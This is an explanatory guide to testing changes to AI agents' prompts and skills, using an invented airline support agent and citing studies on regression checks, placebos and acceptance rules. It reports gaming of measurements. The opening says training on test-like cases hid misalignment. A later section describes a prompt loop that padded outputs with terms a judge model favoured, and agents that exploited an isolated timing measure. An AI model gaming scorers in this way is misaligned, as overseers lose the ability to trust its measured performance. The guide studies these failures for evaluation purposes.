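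Training directly on cases like the test almost solved the problem as measured by that test, but it did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training on material less similar to the test worked better. In these examples a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. This training matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The comparison shows that a model can improve greatly on a familiar type of test without improving on another, but it covers only one family of models and one type of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show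 that dissimilar training material is always better.

The airline's sentence poses a milder form of this risk, because the new tasks come from the same records as the failures it was written to fix, and the scorer is also the same. In a separate test, some staff could pose as customers who want refunds, changes and cancellations, while other staff judge whether each customer got what they asked for.

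### Another implementation of the same idea

An experiment tests a particular piece of code or text, but people usually remember and pass on the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two can differ. They wrote short descriptions of ideas for improving a program that classifies rows in a table, such as filtering out uninformative columns. A language model then turned each description into code many times, starting from scratch each time.

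In the main follow-up, which used 18 classification tasks, the researchers had five programs for each of four ideas. They chose the idea whose programs scored best on average and took its highest-scoring program. They tested this program on new data and compared it with twelve fresh programs written from the same description. They did this under two conditions, one allowing the model only a few coding steps and the other giving it a longer session.

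| Average gain over the unmodified program, in points | Few coding steps | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chosen program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Part of the gain disappears between the first two rows because the data changed. More disappears between the last two because the code changed, leaving a much smaller gain for the idea than the chosen program suggested. Results from different programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one point, which is more than the average gain from the idea. A single implementation could therefore easily make a mildly useful idea look harmful, or a mildly harmful one look useful.

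Rerunning the chosen program with other random seeds would not have exposed this. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had the same accuracy with all three seeds. A program that beat others implementing the same idea on the original data also tended to beat them on the new data, so it is reasonable to keep good code even when the idea behind it is weak.

The size of the gap is much less certain than the table suggests. Its 95% intervals run from 0.08 to 0.82 points and from 0.05 to 1.12, and on the median task it was only about 0.03 and 0.02. The averages also include programs that crashed or strayed from the description. Among programs that a model judged faithful to the description, the gap in the longer sessions was 0.33 points, but only 0.01 when the researchers left out one task. All the prospective programs came from one family of models, so the study gives little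 evidence of how much two different models or two engineers would differ.

Ning and colleagues also did not find that loops should always implement an idea several times. Their four main tests compared ways of scoring an idea, such as by one program or by the average of five, and none showed a clear difference in how good the chosen ideas were.

If the airline copies the exact sentence into another agent's prompt, it should test that sentence there. If it wants to tell other teams that asking for confirmation improves support agents, it also needs to test other versions of the instruction. Several engineers or models could each write one from a short description, without seeing the original, and the airline would report the average gain and the spread. In the study, producing and reviewing a fresh program took less than a minute on average, so most of the airline's work would be running the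 conversations.

### When a reproduction fails

Suppose the airline switches its agent to a second model and tests both prompts on 200 tasks. With the new sentence, the agent solves 15 tasks it had failed without it and fails 14 it had solved (these numbers are also invented). The net gain is one task, or half a percentage point. There are at least three possible explanations for this result, so it doesn't establish that the sentence works only with the first model.

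**The test was too small.** The 95% interval for the second model's gain runs from about −5 to +6 points, so it includes both no effect and the full gain seen with the first model. A test of this size would miss a true gain of 5 points about 40% of the time. The results also don't show that the two models differ. Their gains differ by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the sentence helped both equally. Detecting a 5-point gain with the second model would take about 360 tasks. Showing that one model gains 5 points more than the other would take about 700 tasks per model.

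A result may fail to reproduce because something went wrong in the new setup. One of the programs in *The Implementation Lottery* got only 169 of 988 test cases right, apparently because it stopped calculating before reaching a solution. Anyone who saw only that score would have rejected the idea. Agents may also test a new method unfairly. Prime Intellect reports that its agents sometimes tested a new optimiser without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have dropped promising methods too early. Agents have been particularly weak at reimplementing a method from a description. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents given earlier nanoGPT records and hints about the next improvement struggled to reproduce it, even when the hints were detailed. Those models are now old, but caution is still warranted.

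The airline can check its setup with little effort. It should first confirm in the logs that the second model received the sentence, then make a change with a known effect, such as removing the booking rules from the prompt. If the score hardly moves, the test isn't sensitive enough to show whether the sentence has an effect.

**The finding has a real limit.** The second model may already ask before it cancels, so the sentence has nothing to correct. The airline can check by counting how often each model cancels without asking under the old prompt. If the first does so in 30 of 100 cancellation requests and the second in 3 (also invented numbers), the limit has a plausible explanation. The airline could then predict which other models would benefit and test the prediction on a third one. Without such an explanation, a larger test that again shows no gain would still establish the limit for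 this model, but would provide little evidence about others.

Until it has done this work, the airline should neither extend the claim to the second model nor record that the sentence fails there. The claim that its evidence supports is narrower than the proposer's:

> Adding "confirm before any cancellation" raises the share of solved tasks by about 5 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 9) with the current model, the current booking tools and conversations in English. A test of a second model on 200 tasks found no clear gain but was too small to rule one out. Other languages, tools and wordings are untested.

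On this basis, the airline can keep the sentence in the first model's prompt. The second model should run with the old prompt for now, since nothing yet shows that the extra question is worth asking there.

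## Testing negative cases and the limits of the claim

The airline can now say that its sentence adds about 5 points with the current model in English, but that figure is an average over ordinary conversations. If only five of the 350 tasks involve a customer who has already agreed to cancel, the sentence could fail on all five and the average would barely move. Testers can find such failures directly with negative cases, in which the change should have no effect, the agent should not apply it, or it will probably fail.

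Someone other than the proposer should write the negative cases. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven language models had to discover a hidden rule about number triples, and they tended to test triples that fitted their current guess. Instructions that countered this habit raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%.

| Test | How to build it | Airline case | False belief it can expose |
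|---|---|---|---|
| No effect expected | Choose tasks that the supposed cause cannot influence | A question about baggage | The gain comes from the cause the proposer named |
| Wrong to apply | Keep the trigger and change one fact that reverses the right action | The customer has already confirmed | The rule is right whenever its trigger appears |
| Extreme or borderline input | Vary one quantity in steps until the result changes | Minutes left before a deadline | The result holds over the whole range |
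| Cause removed | Replace or delete the supposed active part and keep everything else | An unrelated instruction of equal length | The content of the change produced the gain |

### Cases where the change should do nothing

The airline runs both prompts on conversations in which nobody asks to cancel. If scores on baggage questions also improve by 5 points, the extra line may be making the agent more careful in general.

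Showing that a change has no meaningful effect takes many cases, because a small test can fail to find a significant difference even when a real one exists. The airline should set a margin beforehand, say 3 percentage points either way, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to fall inside it. In an invented example, the old prompt solves 150 of 200 baggage tasks and the new one solves 151, with different results on 25 tasks. The interval runs from about −4 to +5 points, which is too wide. The airline would need at least 530 such tasks.

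### Cases where applying the change would be wrong

*SkillAligner* (2026) describes a shopping agent that had to buy a "sound column" subwoofer for less than $660. Without a stored skill, it bought the right product. With a skill that recommended searching by only a few distinguishing attributes, it dropped "sound column" from the search and bought an ordinary TV soundbar. Shorter searches are often better, but this one left out the words that defined the product.

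Such failures are fairly common. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills, compared with 0.8% of runs without them. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), 87 of 947 paired tasks went worse with the skill, although the average effect was positive. Some of the 87 were only unstable runs, including one where the run with the skill produced no scored result. A failure should therefore recur before anyone treats it as a counterexample.

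For the airline, an engineer can take 50 real cancellation requests and add a turn in which the customer hears the fee and says yes. The agent should then cancel without asking again. Suppose the old prompt gets 46 of these right and the new one gets 31. The airline has to count the repeated question as a failure, because a customer who says yes twice still ends up with the correct final booking.

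### Extreme and borderline inputs

Suppose customers can cancel free of charge until a deadline and often take five minutes to reply. With an hour left, the extra question costs nothing, but with two minutes left it can cost the customer the fare. Testing several points shows roughly where the result changes:

| Invented results, 30 conversations each | 60 minutes left | 10 minutes left | 2 minutes left |
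|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt correct | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| New prompt correct | 27 | 25 | 12 |

The limit lies somewhere between two and ten minutes, and tests at four, six and eight would narrow it.

Borderline cases can also come from wording. *CART* (2026) describes a system that searches for failures in language models by varying known test cases. It usually found more failures than replaying the original cases did, and the gap was largest where the original cases almost never caused a failure. Passing a test with "please cancel my flight" is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle "get me off this plane".

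### Placebos and removal controls

Almost any added text can change how a model behaves. A placebo keeps the length, position and format of a change but leaves out the content that is supposed to help. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) ran nine model configurations on 56 data tasks. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with a data-science skill written by a language model, and 66.9% with an irrelevant skill about setting up office supplies, matched in length to within 1%.

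The data-science skill beat the placebo by only 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4). This makes it less likely that the skill's useful content made up for the harm done by a longer prompt, which one could have argued without the placebo. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. The models are also old, and 39 of the 56 tasks were so easy or so hard that a skill had little room to affect the results.

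Huang also deleted parts of the skill, a test that can show which part is harmful. In one task, the user asked for missing ages to be filled with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The output used the previous value when the notes were present and the median when they were deleted.

A change should outperform both the unchanged system and a placebo that has the same form but lacks the content supposed to help. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) set this rule in advance for a test in which small models retried 40 programming problems they had failed to solve. The models solved 10 problems when the prompts included real information about past errors and 12 when the prompts had the same form without that information. The test was too small to show that the two kinds of prompt were equally good, but it did not support the claim that the error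 information helped.

The airline could use two placebos, each as long as the original sentence. "Use British spelling throughout" is unrelated to bookings. "Confirm before any upgrade" still requests confirmation, but for upgrades instead of cancellations, so it tests whether asking more questions is enough. Suppose that on the 350 tasks the old prompt solves 192, the spelling placebo 194, the upgrade placebo 195 and the real sentence 210 (these figures are also invented). The airline should compare the real sentence with each placebo directly. It beats the spelling placebo by 4.6 points, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 8.5 if the share of discordant tasks is the same as before, which is reasonable evidence that the sentence's content matters.

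### How Regimes exposed rules that were too broad

Regimes, the loop that Nakajima published in June 2026, starts with the tests that take the least compute. A candidate must pass a check of its code and then run without crashing in an isolated environment. On the 50 questions used for drafting, it must reduce the type of failure it targets without lowering overall accuracy. Only candidates that pass all these tests go on to the 100 held-out questions.

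Over five runs, the loop produced 44 candidates. The code check rejected 1, the drafting questions 27 and the held-out questions 2, which left 14. Both candidates that failed on held-out questions had changed how the system ranks the passages it retrieves. Only one of the 13 ranking changes passed every test. The drafting questions rejected nine of the other twelve, although Nakajima credits the held-out test with rejecting nearly all the ranking changes. The held-out test had little left to reject, and its threshold was lenient.

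The most useful negative cases came from a prompt that the loop kept. It corrected the answers to ten held-out questions but got two wrong that the old prompt had answered correctly. One asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes, and the answer was six. The new prompt told the model to use the most recent value for questions that the benchmark labels "knowledge-update", as it does this one. That works for a changed address, but this question needed a count. The other asked which bike the user had serviced the previous weekend. Nakajima thinks that an instruction to calculate ages from dates led the model to do arithmetic that the question didn't need.

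These failures suggest a narrower rule of using the latest value only if the fact itself has changed. Nakajima proposes replacing such instructions with code that checks for this condition first, but has not built it. The explanation for the failures also needs testing. Deleting the suspected instruction and rerunning the two questions several times would show whether it was the cause.

The same prompt told the model not to answer "I cannot find" when the evidence was present. A negative case for this instruction is a question whose answer is missing from the chat history. The test had six of these, and both prompts handled all six correctly. Six questions are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 39% for the new prompt on such questions (95% upper bound).

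### From "this helps" to a rule with conditions

The airline's invented results support a longer instruction than the original one:

> Before cancelling a booking, ask the customer to confirm. Do not ask again if the customer has already agreed to this cancellation and its fee. If the request is explicit and fewer than ten minutes remain before the fee changes, cancel at once.

*GDPevo* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, suggests that every learned rule should state what evidence triggers it, which outputs it changes and when it stops applying. Two of the four skills it examined in detail had lost such conditions, for example the jurisdiction where a rule was valid.

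The longer instruction is a new candidate, so the airline needs to test it on new negative cases, and on ordinary cancellations to check that the original gain remains.

Exceptions can cause new errors. Huang added a line saying that the user's task takes priority over the skill. This line repaired 12 of the 23 cases that the skill had broken, but it caused 8 new failures and undid 4 of the skill's successes. Selecting rules by task helps only partly. In *SkillsVote* (2026), an agent given a whole library of skills gained 3.3 points on some hard tasks and lost 6.7 on others. Choosing skills for each task changed both figures to 6.0.

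Where possible, a program should check the condition. *ReSkill* (2026) can load a skill only when the agent's last action matches a set pattern, such as just after a search. The airline's cancellation tool could likewise check how many minutes remain and return whether the agent should ask.

### Could the agent have found the result without its experiments?

A removal control can also test the process that produced a change. An agent may run 87 experiments and then report a program that the same model could have written from general knowledge. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, published a procedure for this in September, the Discovery Certification Protocol:

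1. The agent's final result must beat a baseline by a preset amount on sealed data.
2. Fresh agents try to match it. They get the same model, tools, budget, starting information and web pages, but not the first agent's history or any new measurements. Any valid method counts, and a single success refutes the claim.
3. In an optional test, fresh agents continue from the same saved state. Half receive truthful results from their experiments and half receive neutral messages without measurements.

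In the two main tests, which used real data on yachts and radar signals, an agent had to estimate how well 16 versions of a prediction program would perform. It started with two of the values, measured eight more and predicted the other six. For each dataset, 96 fresh agents tried to match its score without measurements, and none succeeded. With zero successes in n independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate at 99% confidence is

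1 − 0.01^(1/n),

which is 0.0468 for n = 96.

All 96 attempts failed, which establishes that a fresh attempt with the same model, information and budget would succeed at most about 4.7% of the time. It doesn't establish that the result is impossible without experiments. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance of all 96 attempts failing, and a stronger model or a larger budget might do better.

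The comparison was also rather one-sided, because the fresh agents lacked eight of the values they had to estimate. However, those values alone would not have been enough, since they would have given a score of 0.30 on the yacht data, where the fresh agents needed 0.72. Another weakness is that the control runs tested only whether an agent could copy a file and finish, not whether it could solve this kind of task.

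The optional test was inconclusive for both datasets. With truthful feedback, 9 of 30 agents reached the target on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, while none did with neutral messages. This suggests that the measurements helped. However, the protocol required the interval for the effect to start at 30 points or higher, and the two intervals started at −8 and +9. Two artificial tasks passed, with all 30 agents reaching the target with truthful feedback and none with neutral messages.

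On a packing problem, a fresh agent without feedback found two valid solutions that both scored slightly higher than the original. The original solution was still good, but the protocol had refuted the claim that the experiments were needed to find one that good.

The airline could give fresh agents the old prompt and the booking rules, but no transcripts of failed conversations. If many of them write an equally good instruction, the sentence still works, but the airline has less reason to pay for a loop that studies transcripts.

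### Gains that come from exploiting the scorer

A change can also raise the score without improving the work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote the prompt of an agent reviewing documents. The agent's reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The new prompt had made it fill its explanations with terms that the LLM judge scored highly.

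A tester can build this negative case by keeping the goal and changing the measurement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up small graphics-card programs that the agents could time only in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. They classed 55% of the original agent's results as exploiting the isolated measure, compared with 32% for a version that had rewritten its own code. These rates come from 38 test combinations. The cause of the decline is unclear because the researchers did not identify which rewrites were responsible.

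Wahi also recommends planting a few cases whose official answer no honest agent could produce. An agent that passes one has probably gained access to the answers. This would not have caught the favoured terms, because that agent didn't need access to the answers. To check for that kind of gain, the airline could ask people who don't know the judge's scores to count unwanted cancellations under each prompt.

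### Why failed candidates belong on record

Counting failed attempts shows how often a system succeeds. Ganesan reports the outcomes of all 104 recorded runs in the main set of experiments: 39 scored better than the version they started from, 58 matched it, 2 did worse and 5 produced nothing valid. Eight of the 39 improvements depended wholly or partly on faults in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Listing only the successes would have made the system look much more reliable.

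Withdrawn results are worth keeping too. İşcan keeps a record of a 6-point gain from a method of distributing attempts between problems, along with the later analysis. The gain disappeared in that analysis once the methods being compared had the same number of attempts. Anyone who finds the same gain can see what probably caused it. The Discovery Certification Protocol keeps every attempt on record, including those that ran out of time, because leaving out one successful attempt by a fresh agent could turn a refuted claim into a pass.

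A system can also use its failures. The agent that Srikanth and colleagues' loop produced includes up to three recurring error messages in its prompts when at least 15% of its candidates fail with errors. The researchers did not test this feature separately.

The record should include the conditions under which a candidate failed. Twelve of Nakajima's 13 changes to retrieval failed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that such changes don't work. The other one raised held-out accuracy from 80% to 85% in a run where the problem it targeted caused half of the failures.

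### When to stop looking for counterexamples

For a random sample of real conversations, the airline can decide with the same formula as the protocol. Ning and colleagues calculate how the number of independent attempts affects both the upper bound and the chance of seeing a rare event at least once:

| Cases | 30 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound if none fails (99% confidence) | 14.2% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
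| Chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of cases | 26% | 62% | 85% | 98% |

The airline should decide before it starts what failure rate it can accept. If it handles 2,000 cancellations a month (an invented figure), a 1% failure rate would affect 20 customers a month.

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Cases written to break the rule are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The airline can stop testing such cases when each condition in the rule has cases that meet it and cases that don't, and a new round of attempts, preferably by another person or model, finds no new kind of failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that no testing will remove all uncertainty, so a company should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, document the remaining risk and keep monitoring.

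The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. A repeated question delays a customer by a few seconds, so an upper bound near 5% may be good enough. A missed deadline can cost the whole fare, so the airline should test several hundred last-minute requests, or pass such requests to staff until it has.

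## Checking that earlier abilities survive

The airline's first test showed a gain of 6 points, from 110 solved tasks to 122. But with the new prompt, the agent failed eight tasks that it had solved with the old one, which is 7.3% of the 110. Software engineers call such a loss a regression, and they rerun old tests after every change to catch it. This is harder with an AI agent because its results also vary from run to run.

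### Telling a loss from noise

In the invented rerun of the old prompt, 24 of the 200 tasks changed outcome, and about half of those (12) would have gone from solved to failed. Eight new failures are fewer than rerunning the old prompt would produce, so that number alone is not evidence of damage.

The pattern of failures may be a sign of a lost ability. Suppose that five of the eight new failures are group bookings, which make up only 12 of the 110 solved tasks (these figures are also invented). If new failures were spread at random over the 110 tasks, five or more would be group bookings in only about one in 3,000 tests. That is suspicious, but group bookings may simply be the airline tasks whose results vary most from run to run, and anyone who searches eight failures for a common feature will probably find one.

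The airline can settle the question by running each of the eight tasks ten more times under each prompt, which takes 160 conversations. It should leave out the original results. It picked these tasks because the old prompt passed and the new one failed, so counting those runs would favour the old prompt even if the two were equally good. A task that succeeds in 9 of 10 new runs with the old prompt and 1 of 10 with the new one has almost certainly got worse (p ≈ 0.0005). A result of 8 against 3 gives p ≈ 0.03, which is weak evidence when eight tasks are each tested separately.

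Suppose the five group bookings do get worse and the other three tasks don't. The transcripts show that the agent now asks every passenger to confirm, and gives up when some don't reply.

### Why some categories need their own limit

If the agent lost all ability to handle group bookings, the airline's average would fall by at most 6 points, because only 12 of the 200 tasks are group bookings that the old prompt solved. Gains on ordinary cancellations could easily hide that drop. Hamm and Zhang consider a separate check on each category most important when some categories are safety checks, such as refusing harmful requests, or when the categories are really different tasks, so that a gain on one does not make up for a large loss on another.

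Each category needs enough tasks of its own. To detect a 10-point fall with 80% power, the airline needs about 120 tasks in the category if a fifth of them change outcome. With a dozen group bookings and one run each, it would detect only a very large fall. More categories also mean more false alarms. With six categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless change has a 26% chance of failing at least one check. The airline could divide that rate among the categories, as it would among several candidates. But with a stricter threshold it would miss more real losses, so for a safety category it is better to accept a few false alarms.

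### How much keep-if-better breaks

Wang and colleagues replaced the keep-if-better rule with their SAGE rule in a system that edits skill documents. They also measured how often accepted edits do this kind of damage. Their regression rate is the share of tasks solved by the current skill that an accepted edit breaks. The ranges below cover four language models.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, keep-if-better | Regression rate, SAGE |
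|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% |
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% |

SAGE had the lower rate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, for example, the rate fell from 42.8% to 0%.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many solved tasks an unchanged skill would lose on a second run, so part of the 42.8% may be noise. The zeros probably understate the real losses. SAGE rejects edits that break too many validation tasks, and the definition of the regression rate suggests it is measured on those same tasks. Edits selected for few losses would then show few losses on those tasks, even where the agent passed only by luck.

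SAGE's treatment of losses is still useful to the airline. With w wins, ℓ losses and λ as the number of wins needed to make up for one loss, an edit must satisfy

w − λℓ > 0,

and its share of wins among the discordant tasks must be significantly above λ/(1 + λ). If the airline considers a loss twice as bad as a win is good, its 20 wins and 8 losses give 20 − 16 = 4, which is positive. But the share of wins, 71%, is barely above the required 67%, and the p-value is about 0.38, compared with 0.018 when wins and losses count equally. The airline has to choose λ before it sees the results, since the choice decides the outcome here.

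A simpler rule is to count the tasks a change fixes and the tasks it breaks separately. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that treats each new version of an agent as a software release and lists every task whose outcome changed. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, one candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28. A keep-if-better rule would have accepted it for the net gain of 14, but the system rejected it because it broke 4% of the tasks that had worked. The candidates it accepted broke between two and five tasks each.

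Zhang also ran the system without this check, on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena:

| WebArena | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed | 214 | 230 |
| Tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Releases that broke more than a preset limit | 0 | 4 |
| Final score on separate test tasks | 34.2 | 35.0 |

The check prevented most of the measured losses and lowered the final score slightly, if at all. Zhang gives one figure per setting, so the 0.8-point difference could be chance. The counts of broken tasks come from the development tasks that the check uses, so they have the same weakness as SAGE's zeros.

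### TAME: a margin, a tolerance and a reference point

Checking each change against the version before it leaves a gap, because small losses can add up. Hamm and Zhang published an acceptance model in December 2026, called TAME, that shows how. A candidate c′ replaces the incumbent c only if it passes two checks:

average(c′) − average(c) ≥ τ

score of c′ on category k ≥ a(k) − η, for every category k

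The margin τ is the smallest gain in the average that counts. The tolerance η is the largest loss the airline will accept in any one category. The reference point a(k), which the paper calls the anchor, is the level the category's score has to stay near. It can be the incumbent's score, the score of the version the loop started from, or the best score of any accepted version.

Suppose the airline gives group bookings and all other tasks equal weight, with a margin of 1 point and a tolerance of 5 points. Each proposed change lowers group bookings by 5 points and raises the rest by 7 (all numbers invented):

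| Changes accepted | Group bookings | Other tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 27% | 51% |
| 2 | 70% | 34% | 52% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 30% | 90% | 60% |

All ten changes stay within the tolerance and pass when each is compared with the incumbent, yet group bookings lose 50 points in total. If each is compared with the starting version instead, the first change passes but the second fails, because 70% is more than 5 points below 80%.

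Once a category has improved, its best score is higher than its score in the starting version. Hamm and Zhang calculate an example with a tolerance of 2 points, in which one category first rises from 50% to 80%. Each later proposal lowers that category by 1.9 points and raises the other by 3.5.

| Reference point | First category at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 32.5% | 65.0% |
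| Starting version | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level reached | 78.1% | 45.8% |

A stricter reference point preserves more of the first category but lowers the final average. No rule can avoid this trade-off when every available change helps one category and harms the other.

Hamm and Zhang prove that with a fixed starting point, no category falls more than η + 2ε below its starting score, however many changes the loop accepts. ε is the largest error in any measured score, and the bound holds with a probability that the user sets. The same bound holds for the best level. In practice the guarantee is very loose. With six categories, 100 tasks in each and a run of 300 decisions, ε is about 24 points, so the bound is 54 points. Reducing it to 8 points takes 20,000 tasks per category. In simulations with 100 tasks, the actual losses were much smaller, at most 25 points in any run that used the starting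 version.

### What happened in real prompt-editing loops

Hamm and Zhang also compared the rules in their loop for arithmetic and geometry problems, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, as both solver and editor. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 decisions per run. They counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 20 points below its starting score with any prompt the loop put into use.

| Acceptance rule | Gain in the average, in points | Runs that lost a category on the way | Runs with a lost category at the end |
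|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 44 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin only | 40 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and incumbent | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and starting version | 37 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and best level | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without a check on categories, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, though none of those losses still showed in the final prompt. With the starting version or the best level as a fixed reference, none of 30 runs lost a category. In one run, success on simple geometry dropped from 29% to 2% and stayed low for 21 of the 50 decisions, but finished at 89%. Such temporary losses matter if the airline puts every accepted prompt live, because customers will use the bad versions, but if only the final prompt goes live, testing that prompt is enough.

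With the fixed references, the gain was 6 to 10 points smaller than with keep-if-better. The margin accounts for part of this difference, since the rule with a margin and no category check gained 4 points less than keep-if-better.

The incumbent check lost no category in this experiment either, so the experiment does not show that a fixed reference is better. Each run accepted only about four changes, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that a fixed reference is better comes from simulations with 300 decisions, in which improvements to one category often hurt another. The incumbent check lost a category in 20% to 58% of these runs, depending on the simulated problem, while the fixed references did so in at most 1%. In the worst of the three problems, the incumbent check had lost a category in 15% of runs after 100 decisions and in 58% after 300, as expected if losses accumulate.

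The margin protects the average in a similar way. In a separate test, the loop started from a strong prompt that left little to gain, and tested each change on newly drawn tasks. Without a margin, the true average fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted changes brought no gain. With a margin of one standard error, no run fell that far, and the final gain was about the same (3.4 points, compared with 3.7 without a margin). A margin of two standard errors cut the gain to 1.3 points.

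The starting version is a sensible reference for most of the airline's categories. The best level suits abilities that the airline must not lose again, such as keeping one passenger's booking private from another. Luck tends to inflate the highest of several measurements, so the airline should set the reference a little below the best level. Hamm and Zhang subtracted one standard error.

### Self-Regression-Test: building tests from past runs

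Category scores show that something has got worse, but not what the agent did wrong. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, attach a small set of tests to each skill in an agent's library. A language model writes eight tests per skill from up to 64 earlier runs, both successful and failed. It rewords the original tasks so that a skill can't pass by reproducing a memorised answer. The tests are of three kinds:

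- **Outcome tests** check the result. After a date change, the airline's booking must show the new date.
- **Trace tests** check the steps. The agent must look up the fare rules before it quotes a fee.
- **Negative tests** forbid something that went wrong before. The agent must not cancel the return flight when the customer asked to cancel only the outbound one.

Trace tests catch damage that can be missed when only the answer is checked. In an example from the paper, an edit gives a search skill a better method of ranking passages but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same wherever there are no duplicates, so the outcome tests pass. A trace test fails because it requires the missing step, and the proposer restores that step while keeping the new ranking method.

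The system accepts an edit that passes every test and rejects it immediately if more than half of the tests fail and are marked critical. Otherwise, the system tells the proposer which input failed and what the agent should have done, and allows up to three attempts at a repair. The tests stay frozen throughout. When Yi and colleagues let the system rewrite the tests while it could see the candidate edit, 24% of the repaired and accepted versions did worse on old tasks, compared with 9% when the tests were frozen.

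Yi and colleagues added the tests to four systems that edit skills and ran each on three benchmarks. After hundreds of rounds of editing, accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher with the tests in all twelve combinations. Accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The tests added about 14% to the running time in the default setting. Without the negative tests, accuracy on old tasks fell by a further 4.1 points.

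To measure how often the tests were wrong, the researchers constructed 600 edits, half of them harmful. The tests wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless edits and missed 11% of the harmful ones. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 proposals were harmful (an invented share), the tests would let 22 harmful edits through and block 64 harmless ones. Edits that the systems had actually proposed were somewhat harder to judge. F1, a score that combines both kinds of error, was 0.85 on 150 of these, compared with 0.90 on the constructed edits.

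The airline could use the same procedure for its group bookings. It would turn the failed conversations into a negative test that forbids asking every passenger and an outcome test that requires the cancellation to go through once the organiser has agreed. The proposer can then add "for a group booking, the organiser's confirmation is enough" to the prompt, and the airline would test the longer prompt as a new candidate.

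### When the tests themselves are wrong

A test built from past behaviour also preserves past mistakes. Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as if they were correct, built tests from them, and then submitted the proper fixes. The tests blocked 31% of these fixes. This fell to 8% under a retirement rule, which drops an outcome test when a candidate's answer contradicts the test but matches the known correct answer. With the rule, the system missed 12% of ordinary harmful edits, up from 11% without it.

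The rule works only where a correct answer exists independently of the test, and it doesn't help if that answer is wrong. When the airline changes its refund policy, answers based on the old policy become wrong. A person who knows the policy should then retire the affected tests and record why. The proposer should not be able to retire tests, because it could get a change accepted by removing the tests that the change fails.

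### Do strict checks freeze the system?

Requiring that a system never get worse at anything may also stop it from improving. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strong conflict between categories, using a fixed starting reference reduced the gain by 13 to 20 points compared with keep-if-better, and in two of the three problems the loop accepted only a few changes. Tests that are too literal have a similar effect. When Yi and colleagues required answers to match the old ones exactly, the system rejected 33% of all proposals instead of 14%, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 60.9% to 54.1%, with almost no gain on old tasks.

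Allowing a small loss can avoid much of this drawback, and repair also helps. With moderate conflict, a check that allowed no measured loss against the incumbent gained 8, 53 and 3 points in the three simulated problems. A check that allowed a loss of up to 5 points against the starting version gained 46, 58 and 16 points, and lost a category in at most 1% of runs. Without repair, Yi and colleagues' system rejected twice as many proposals, and its accuracy on new tasks was 3.2 points lower.

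The proposer can also do more work before it submits anything. Hamm and Zhang simulated a proposer that built each candidate in ten steps and chose among sixteen drafts at each step. In one problem it gained 51 points in 100 decisions, while a proposer that submitted single random edits gained 17 points in 300. Each candidate required about 20,000 rough evaluations, so this makes sense only where those evaluations use few resources.

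Some changes are meant to break old behaviour. With the airline's sentence in its prompt, the agent will fail any old test that expects it to cancel at once. Before the experiment, the airline should list the tests that the change is meant to break, and treat every other new failure as a possible regression. If two categories still conflict after repair, the airline has to decide which matters more, or give group bookings their own prompt.

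### Abilities that no test measures

Tests protect only the abilities they cover. Yi and colleagues found that after an accepted edit, performance fell on 4% of old tasks that resembled at least one test, compared with 18% of those that resembled none. Changes to several skills at once are also harder to check. When two skills changed together, an additional joint test caught 71% of the regressions that separate tests had missed, but it caught only 52% when five changed. The tests were weakest on actions that can't be undone, which for an airline include many cancellations.

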